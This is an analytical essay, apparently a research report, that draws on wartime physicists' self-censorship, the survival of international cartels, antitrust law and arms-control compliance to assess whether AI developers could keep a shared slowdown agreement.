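British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but the Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper calculating that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Szilard realised that withholding work would hurt a young physicist's career more than a famous one's, and he proposed a fund to compensate those who had not yet made a name. The government's uranium committee did not act on the proposal. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they felt the need.

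This arrangement depended on authors recognising which results were dangerous. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new, fissionable element. The element was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb, and Szilard persuaded Turner to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, in Berkeley, on the first step in the same process. They published it because they had not seen its connection to fission, not because they had refused to cooperate.

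Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a better method. That spring he proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, and he became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors, who sent him papers they had doubts about publishing. He circulated these among the members and told the editors which ones to hold. Authors could expect publication later, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, according to Weart, Breit had American fission research under complete control. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was voluntary. It was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

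Breit needed far less agreement than Szilard had needed a year earlier. He worked through a few editors in one country, who could stop a paper even if its author didn't know it was dangerous. An American who waited also ran little risk of losing priority to someone in Paris or Berlin, because physicists there had already gone silent. The war had also changed people's minds. As the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months before, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Loyalty to one's own side, which had worked against the socialists' pledge in 1914, made this limit easier to keep.

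### The graphite measurement

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found the number small enough for graphite to work as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it after Pegram asked him to.

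German physicists made their own measurements later that year. In a report dated January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, which is made with a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough heavy water. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. He adds that French, British and Soviet scientists also passed over carbon, so the secrecy also kept useful knowledge from friends.

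The evidence doesn't support a much stronger word than "conceivably". According to Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, Hanle had already pointed out that impurities could explain the bad result, and army officials still preferred heavy water because pure enough graphite looked too expensive. If he is right, Fermi's figure might not have changed their decision. A working reactor would also have been only one step towards a bomb, and the American project eventually cost two billion dollars. Withholding the number did the Americans very little harm and may have slowed the Germans, but nobody can say by how much.

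### Heisenberg's twelve people

Szilard and Breit sought agreement only on their own side. The one well-known claim that physicists on both sides could have reached an agreement comes from Heisenberg. After the war he told the journalist Robert Jungk that in the summer of 1939 twelve people could still have prevented the atomic bomb by agreeing among themselves. Jungk printed the remark in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*. Heisenberg and Fermi, two obvious candidates for the twelve, had a chance to discuss such an agreement when they met in the United States that summer, but nothing came of their meeting.

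Twelve people were almost certainly too few. By that summer the German army and the education ministry had both taken up fission, and physicists were working on it in at least five countries. Important ideas later came from people nobody would have thought to include, such as Turner and two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb, where others had assumed tons. The twelve would also have needed some way to check what colleagues in Berlin were doing for the army. A few months before that summer, physicists from friendly countries had failed to agree even on delaying their papers.

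In September 1941 Heisenberg visited Bohr, his old teacher and friend, in German-occupied Copenhagen. In a postwar letter to Jungk, he recalled asking Bohr whether physicists should work on uranium in wartime. He also recalled indicating that a bomb was possible but would take an enormous technical effort. Physicists could therefore have truthfully told their governments that it would probably come too late for this war. By this account, Heisenberg was sounding Bohr out about restraint by both sides.

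Bohr remembered something very different. After reading Jungk's book, he drafted several letters to Heisenberg but never sent them. His family released them in 2002. In them he recalls that Heisenberg was certain Germany would win, and gave him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could, under Heisenberg's leadership, to develop atomic weapons. Bohr writes that he noticed no hint that German physicists were trying to prevent this.

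Both men were writing more than ten years after the conversation, and Heisenberg had to explain his work for Hitler's government. Bohr's drafts are strong evidence that he did not hear a proposal, but they don't establish what Heisenberg meant to say. Heisenberg could not have spoken plainly without risking a charge of treason. Bohr would have found even a plain offer hard to accept, since he could not check it and had no authority over physicists in Britain or America. When he escaped from Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allies, he still believed that Heisenberg had told him about a German bomb project.

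## How long firms from different countries keep shared limits

Firms have been agreeing to limit competition with foreign rivals since the nineteenth century, so their record is much longer than the physicists'. A *cartel* is a group of competing firms that agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers to raise their profits. Each member could sell more by undercutting the others, but holds back because the others do too. Customers pay higher prices as a result, and most countries now ban cartels. Cartels can therefore show how long rivals keep a limit, but not whether the limit is good.

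Cartels are also an easier case than a slowdown in AI. Their members earn more by holding back, while a developer that slows down gives up sales for a benefit it shares with everyone else. And citric acid output is easier to measure than progress inside a laboratory.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 cartels with members from more than one country, all of which American or European authorities had caught since 1990. Each cartel had between two and 35 members, and 40% of the cartels were in chemicals. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven, and their durations ranged from about one year to 29.

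| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Share | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by the authorities or a complaint | 49 | 60% | 7.8 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 21% | 10.3 |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 9% | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7% | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 2% | 4.5 |

Under an amnesty policy, the first member to confess can escape fines and prison. Levenstein and Suslow count these 17 cases as natural deaths, because a member that once found the cartel worth keeping must have changed its mind. Shell, for instance, applied for leniency in March 2005, a month after the members of a European wax cartel failed to agree on prices. So members' own decisions ended more agreements than the six cases of cheating suggest.

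Even so, few of these cartels collapsed by themselves. They operated for a combined 654 years, and 30 of them ended through amnesty, cheating or outside competition, a rate of about 4.6% a year. If that rate stayed constant and the authorities never stepped in, half of such cartels would last at least 15 years.

That figure is probably too high for cartels in general, because prosecutors seldom pursue one that falls apart within weeks. The quickest cartel failures are therefore more likely to go unrecorded, unlike failed political pledges, which are more likely to leave a record.

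Older cases also suggest that secret cheating is less of a threat than the prisoner's dilemma implies. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed detailed histories of 19 industries with 50 periods of collusion. Just over a third of these periods ended because of new competitors, about a quarter because members failed to agree on terms, often after market conditions had changed, and fewer than a tenth because of cheating. In broader samples that count cheating and open disagreement together, they account for 24% to 59% of breakdowns.

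A cartel's high prices attract new competitors, who threaten the cartel. In the early 1990s a few companies, led by Roche of Switzerland, controlled the trade in vitamin B6. Chinese producers, who were not members, raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by 1994 the cartel had given up. A slowdown among today's leading AI developers would give outsiders a similar opening, though a newcomer to AI would first need the chips.

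### What the lasting cartels did

About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices so that members could check on one another. Makers of insulated pipes had their auditors certify each firm's annual sales. Cardboard producers reported to Fides, a company in Zurich, which combined the figures and sent back totals that were supposed to hide each firm's sales. A neutral office like this lets rivals check on one another while keeping some secrets, and an outside evaluator of AI models would have a similar job.

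A third of the cartels also agreed in advance what to do when a member sold more than its share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer selling above its share had to slow its sales. If it was still well over at the end of the year, it bought vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. This removed much of the gain from overselling, and nobody had to prove that the firm had cheated. In any given year, cartels with such a scheme had about 86% less risk of ending for reasons other than antitrust action than otherwise similar cartels without one.

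Cartels that punished members were about four times as likely as others to break up on their own. Firms mostly resorted to punishment when they were already quarrelling over the terms, so this doesn't show that punishment is harmful, but it does suggest that retaliation rarely saves an agreement in trouble. Real cartels were more forgiving than the players in the repeated game described earlier, where one breach ends cooperation for good. American sugar refiners heard accusations much as a court would, then ignored most violations or matched them. Bromine producers negotiated a payment from the offender. Cartels turned to price wars late, and even these didn't always end cooperation. When a pipe maker refused the industry leader's terms, prices in major markets fell by 20%, but the producers kept meeting.

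The evidence fits the game-theoretic argument about patience better. A cartel's risk of a natural death was more than three times as high when one of its members earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. Such a firm needs money now and may not survive to enjoy the later profits of restraint. General interest rates made no difference in this sample, but Levenstein and Suslow found in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* that American cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. An AI developer that has borrowed heavily to build data centres might be a poor partner for the same reason.

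The number of members had no measurable effect on how long a cartel lasted, which is surprising given the physicists' experience in 1939. But the sample includes only cartels that formed. Having more members may make an agreement harder to reach without making it harder to keep.

Members of all 81 cartels met face to face. Levenstein and Suslow take this as a sign of how much trust matters. It also means a government can seriously damage a cartel by keeping its members from travelling, as governments did with the socialists in 1917.

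### What happened when their countries fell out

International cartels often operated openly and signed contracts before competition law applied to them. Most ended through causes such as war and quarrels over market shares, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. *Cartel contract duration* (Suslow 2005) examines a sample of 71 such formal agreements from between the world wars. The 28 that ended before the Second World War had lasted 3.7 years on average. The average for all 71 was 8.3 years, so the other 43 must have averaged about 11 years. Cheating and disagreement ended 24% of the whole sample. External shocks ended 42%, chiefly the war, which broke up many agreements that had already survived the usual causes of failure.

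War can end an agreement by removing the penalty for breaking it. Before 1914, Dow Chemical and a group of German bromine producers had divided the world's markets between them. If Dow broke the agreement, the Germans could flood its markets with cheap bromine. Once it was clear that the Germans could no longer export from Europe, Dow began selling in the regions reserved for them. Dow didn't need a patriotic motive, because the Germans could no longer retaliate.

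In 1901, armour-plate producers from Britain, Germany, France, Italy and the United States, including Vickers and Krupp, set up the Harvey United Steel Company in London to pool their patents. Armour makers also cooperated on prices for foreign orders. Neither arrangement limited how much armour a navy could buy. Each government wanted a strong supplier at home, and these arrangements helped keep one in business. The company closed shortly before the First World War, when its patents had lost most of their value.

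The explosives makers had closer ties. The Nobel Dynamite Trust, founded in London in 1886, owned both British and German dynamite companies. In 1897 it and its German partners agreed with Du Pont and other American firms to stay out of each other's home markets. When war came, the British and German governments wanted all the explosives their factories could make, and the two halves of the trust supplied opposing armies. Common ownership is about as strong a tie as private firms can have, but in 1915, roughly a year into the war, the trust's shareholders divided it along national lines.

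In March 1939 the main industrial federations of Britain and Germany met in Düsseldorf. They agreed to replace "destructive competition" with arrangements on prices and markets, which each industry would negotiate for itself. If firms in a third country refused to join, the federations might ask their own governments for help. The British government had encouraged the talks, hoping to protect exports and improve relations with Berlin, and Germany needed foreign currency. On 15 March, while the delegates were meeting, German troops entered Prague. The federations issued their agreement anyway, but the British government cancelled a visit by the trade minister, Oliver Stanley. Little came of the agreement before war broke out in September.

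Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German chemical company IG Farben kept their agreement going for longer. In 1929 Standard gave IG shares in exchange for the rights outside Germany to IG's process for making oil from coal. The two firms agreed that IG would broadly stay out of the oil business and Standard out of chemicals, and that a joint company would handle inventions that fell in between, which included synthetic rubber. Standard gave IG the details of its butyl rubber in 1938, but IG did not share its full knowledge of a rival type, buna. The German government would not allow it, because it wanted rubber for a war and did not want to help a possible enemy make it.

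A few weeks after war broke out in Europe, representatives of the two companies met in The Hague and divided their joint patents, with Standard taking the rights for the United States and for the British and French empires. In March 1942, with Japan in control of most of the world's natural rubber, the American government ended what remained of their arrangement by bringing an antitrust case. Standard did not contest the charges, paid a fine, and released the patents for free use during the war. The company maintained that American industry had learned more from the Germans than it had given away.

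The rubber episode is the most troubling precedent for AI. IG could formally remain a partner while its government decided what it was allowed to share, and Standard had no way to make it share more. A Chinese or American developer under similar orders might attend every meeting and still withhold its most important result.

### Whether competition law allows a slowdown

Prosecutors ended most of the 81 modern cartels, and an agreement among AI laboratories to slow down could fall under the same law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, so good intentions are no defence. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

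Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to four kinds of pause proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the first, a laboratory decides on its own to pause after a model fails a safety test. This involves no agreement, so the legal risk is small. In the second, laboratories sign a contract to pause whenever one of them fails, and a court may well treat this as a restriction of output and condemn it per se. In the third, each laboratory separately contracts with the same auditor to pause whenever the auditor reports a failure at any of them. One firm's failure would still hold back another's product, but objective tests and an independent auditor would give the laboratories an argument for the rule of reason. The fourth, a pause required by law, would not violate the Sherman Act.

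Felstead thinks that most other safety work, such as testing each other's models or reporting incidents, would probably survive a legal challenge. But the uncertainty may still deter companies from doing it. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring cases. Private parties file most of the suits and can claim three times their losses.

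He surveys several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which places joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill.
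- The two federal agencies could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety work.
- Laboratories could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue.

Only the first remedy directly addresses a pause. The proposed information exemption would let laboratories warn each other of a danger, but it does not clearly allow them to agree to stop. Guidelines and letters do not prevent private plaintiffs from suing, and a new administration can reverse them.

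Even the first remedy may do less than it appears to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. Laboratories that defended a pause by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Congress would have to say explicitly that safety counts, or exempt such pauses altogether.

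Amodei was still pointing to legal obstacles in September 2026, so at least one leading developer did not consider the problem solved by then.

### If one of the laboratories is Chinese

The Sherman Act also covers trade "with foreign nations", so an agreement that included a Chinese partner would still be subject to American law. China's own Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology, though it allows exemptions. The laboratories would therefore need permission in both countries. Inspecting each other's unreleased models could also require American export licences.

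An order from Beijing might protect Chinese developers from American antitrust suits over shared limits. In 2005 American buyers began suing Chinese vitamin C producers for fixing export prices, and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce told the court that it had required the producers to fix them. A jury found against the producers in 2013, but in 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for Chinese law. An American laboratory that had voluntarily agreed to limits with Chinese developers could hardly rely on that defence.

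Relief for the American side would also be harder to obtain. The research act is meant to strengthen American competitiveness, so it fits poorly with a pact to slow down alongside a Chinese rival. Felstead mentions the Defense Production Act as a subject for further study, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. But the agreements must serve national defence, and a president would have to show that an agreement with a Chinese company does. If both governments instead required their own developers to pause, no private agreement would be needed and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. American developers who want to leave negotiations with China to diplomats are therefore also taking less legal risk.

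## How states leave or secretly break agreements

If Washington and Beijing both ordered their developers to slow down, the limit would last only as long as both governments kept their word. Scholars generally agree that states keep most of the treaties they sign, but disagree about why. The reason matters to anyone planning a treaty that would require its members to give up more than most treaties do.

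### What a good record proves

Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They present this as an assumption because they doubt anyone could measure it. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and nobody knows how to weigh the invasions against the borders it respected. The rival claim, that states keep treaties only while it suits them, is just as hard to test.

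They think their assumption is plausible for several reasons. Officials are short of time, and following an agreed rule is easier than constantly working out whether to break it. A state can refuse to sign a treaty that harms it, and a long negotiation usually adapts the text to the agencies that must carry it out. Officials also feel bound by a treaty, so a breach has worse consequences than the same act would have had without one. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have answered with a suitable countermeasure. Building one in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 would have put every kind of cooperation at risk.

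If states mostly intend to comply, most breaches must have causes other than bad faith. Chayes and Chayes blame ambiguous wording, lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change an economy. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them, although it had promised not to hide anything from Soviet monitoring. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of them. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. On this view, clearer rules and technical assistance do more good than punishment.

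Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes cheat on purpose. Their main example is a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. Chayes and Chayes compare such cases to driving slightly above the speed limit, which the police tolerate. The treaty survived, but the United States had also made progress on later arms agreements conditional on settling the radar issue, which looks much like a penalty.

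In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but attribute this to the treaties states choose to sign. They imagine a school board member who cuts her orchestras' rehearsals by 75%, hears hardly any wrong notes at their concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, though the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states can make compliance easy by agreeing only to what they would have done anyway.

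What matters, in their view, is the *depth* of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each of two states holds back by an amount x, between 0 and 1, which costs it x² and is worth 2x to its rival. If both hold back, each gets 2x − x² per round. A cheat gets 2x once, and then nothing if the agreement collapses for good. With δ again as the weight of the next round, restraint pays if

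(2x − x²)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2x,

which works out as δ ≥ x/2. A shallow limit of x = 0.2 lasts between governments with a δ of only 0.1, but it is worth just 0.36 per round to each. The best limit, x = 1, is worth 1 per round and needs a δ of 0.5.

Downs and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model of trade in which each side would charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. To sustain a 5% cut, each side has to threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

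Much of the Cold War record fits their argument. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers while allowing more missiles on submarines. SALT II, in 1979, let each side increase its long-range land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40%, and its total number of nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Both sides could keep most of their existing plans.

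Trade agreements followed the same pattern. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed the accused country's power to veto a ruling against it. For oil tankers, a treaty limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but until 1978 discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners complied. The new rule made violations easier both to detect and to punish, so this case can't show which change did more to increase compliance.

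One weakness in the argument of Downs and colleagues is that it depends on what a state would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe. In 1991 the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut each side's warheads by about 40% with no formal penalties, which looks like a deep agreement without enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was vanishing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have built. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute.

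Critics of Chayes and Chayes still have the stronger argument. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only about forty interesting cases of "inconvenient" commitments in two centuries of American foreign policy, and they read this as a sign that wilful breaches are rare. But Keohane would also have found few cases if governments rarely signed anything inconvenient. The most useful evidence therefore comes from limits on things that governments badly wanted.

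### The naval treaties

In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing to scrap 66 American, British and Japanese battleships and battle cruisers, built, under construction or planned. Together they came to nearly 1.9 million tons. The delegates saved a few of them, including Japan's new battleship *Mutsu*, but accepted most of the plan. The treaty of February 1922 also stopped most new construction of such ships for ten years and capped the total tonnage of each navy:

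| | Battleships and battle cruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The battleship limits allowed Japan three tons for every five American tons. Japan's admirals had wanted three and a half, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew Japan would settle for three. In return, the United States promised not to fortify Guam or the Philippines any further, which made it much harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan.

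This was a deep agreement by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since navies scrapped ships already under construction. It was not quite as deep as the tonnage suggests, because all three governments had some reason to want to stop building. Congress did not want to pay for the American programme, Britain was in debt, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

The five navies bound by the Washington treaty moved their competition to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and all five navies began building cruisers of about that size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser numbers. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those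 caps. The Washington treaty had also let navies turn some unfinished battleships and battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, the type of ship that later decided the Pacific war.

States also cheated. Downs and colleagues call the treaty the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, each came to almost 36,000 tons, although the limit for converted ships like these was 33,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were about a fifth larger than announced.

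Ambiguity in the treaty explains part of this, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The American navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines, and nobody had defined the "fortifications" that Japan had agreed not to build on its Pacific islands. But ambiguity doesn't explain why one cruiser was a fifth heavier than its government declared. The treaty had no inspectors, and according to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations and responded weakly to those it noticed. Still, Britain, the United States and Japan stayed within their battleship limits until these expired at the end of 1936.

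The limits expired because Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. The treaty let any member give two years' notice without stating a reason. Japan's interest had changed since 1922. The navy minister in 1922, Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that Japan could never outbuild the United States, and that holding the Americans to five tons for every three Japanese tons was better than a race. Many younger officers considered the ratio an insult and a danger. In 1931 the army seized Manchuria, which made a conflict with the United States more likely. In 1933 and 1934 the navy forced out senior officers who supported the treaties.

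American policy had changed too. Congress had left the navy well below its treaty strength, so for years the actual balance favoured Japan more than the official ratio did. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limit. If Japan stayed in the treaty, it would now face in practice the inferiority it had so far accepted mainly on paper. Japan asked for equal limits, and when the other powers refused, its delegates walked out of a new conference in January 1936. In November 1937 Japan laid down *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the old treaty allowed.

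### The test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded more than a hundred nuclear devices in 1958, then stopped testing for almost three years without signing anything. Each government announced its own halt and set its own conditions. In March, after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union declared a halt and said it would feel free to resume if the others continued. The others kept testing, and it resumed in the autumn. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were to begin in Geneva. He said he would extend the suspension year by year if the Soviet Union also held back and the two sides made progress on an inspection system. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped.

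The negotiators in Geneva never agreed on inspection. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted up to twenty visits a year to suspicious sites. The Soviets offered three. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to test, though it would give notice first. The Soviet government replied with a promise not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. The United States continued to hold back, although it had not promised to.

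France, which took no part in the talks, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet government warned that it could not ignore tests by an American ally. On 30 August 1961 it announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in about nine weeks, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September.

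The French tests gave Moscow an excuse that fitted its own wording, since France was a Western power, but they probably weren't the main reason it resumed testing. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July, during the crisis over Berlin that led to the Wall a month later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note objecting that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev told Sakharov in front of the other scientists to leave politics to the politicians.

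The moratorium also became harder to keep over time. In late 1958 both sides had just finished a series of tests and needed months to study the results, so they gave up little by not testing. By 1961 their laboratories had new designs that they could not prove without a test. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, a shallow limit had become deep, although its terms had not changed. A limit on training AI models might follow the same course as developers gather more chips and ideas that they cannot use.

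Inspection had little to do with how the moratorium ended, though negotiators had spent three years on it. Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and its largest explosions were impossible to miss. But the other side lacked warning. A programme of more than fifty tests takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been at work while the diplomats were still talking. The governments had also not agreed on what counted as a test. During the moratorium Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, carried out about 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT, and Washington did not count them as tests.

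### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required almost nothing new of the United States. The Soviet Union, which would have had to close a working programme, signed but expanded the programme instead. By 1974 it had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise making vaccines and medicines, which provided a believable cover for buying fermenters, hiring biologists and handling dangerous germs. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak in the late 1980s.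 He also said the plant he had run at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce about 300 tons of anthrax in a wartime production run. Most figures on the programme's scale come from insiders like him, and outsiders can check only some of them.

The first strong sign that the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention was an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but several Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the weapons programme. He had directed a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, the programme's ostensibly civilian arm. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and their experts visited four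 Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then investigated in Sverdlovsk and found that nearly all the victims had been downwind of the military compound on a single day.

Fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force in 1975 and Pasechnik's defection. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.9 would give a penalty fourteen years away a weight of only 0.23. This is well below the 0.5 needed for cooperation in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, even between rivals who don't care about each other's gains, so even a patient government could have reason to cheat if it expected to stay hidden that long.

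The penalty was also mild when it came. Washington and London said little in public because they were negotiating arms reductions with Gorbachev and did not want to weaken him. Downs and colleagues cite Fred Iklé, an American strategist who had argued in 1961 that detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

Chayes and Chayes' usual explanations fit this case poorly. The convention allows work with germs for protective purposes, which blurs the line between permitted and banned work, but no reading of it allows the mass production of anthrax. Moscow also had the means to comply. Suspicion may have played a part, though. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had kept a secret programme too. The United States had in fact closed its programme, but the lack of inspections harmed it as well, because it had no good way to prove that it was complying.

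Civilian scientists were important from the beginning. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and later vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that molecular biology could produce new weapons. Official doctrine had suppressed genetics until the mid-1960s, and military money offered a way to rebuild the field. The virologist Viktor Zhdanov, who had proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in 1958, chaired the council that oversaw the science. Many junior staff did not know what their work was for. Those who did had signed secrecy agreements and could have been imprisoned for speaking out. The scientists who exposed the programme did so only after leaving the country.

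In February 1975, a month before the convention took effect, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. Researchers had voluntarily stopped some experiments the year before, and the participants agreed on precautions for resuming the work. Soviet scientists attended, but their presence does not show that any of them knew about the weapons programme or misled anyone. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the Soviet scientists did not have to discuss them. The Asilomar rules dealt with laboratory accidents, and a scientist could follow them sincerely while his government used the same techniques for weapons.

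Members of the convention still accuse one another of violating it. The United States alleged violations by Russia and North Korea in 2025, and Russia has accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The convention still has no inspectorate to examine such charges.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had the verification that the biological convention lacked. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, even though the two governments extended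 the treaty in 2021 for five years, the longest extension its text allowed.

In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, accusing the United States of violating the treaty. To withdraw, Russia would have had to give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and the United States called the step invalid. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Within months the United States also stopped sharing data, and each side had to rely on its own intelligence. Verification failed before the limits did because it needed daily cooperation between two governments that were by then supporting opposite sides in a war.

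New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, and says it never got an answer. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov says the treaty wasn't extended because the United States wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, and Gatilov leaves out that Russia had suspended the treaty three years earlier.

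American officials give a different reason, which is that the Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, explains that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and that the Chinese government insists the two make large cuts before it accepts any limit. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account, so the negotiation now concerns five countries' arsenals rather than two.

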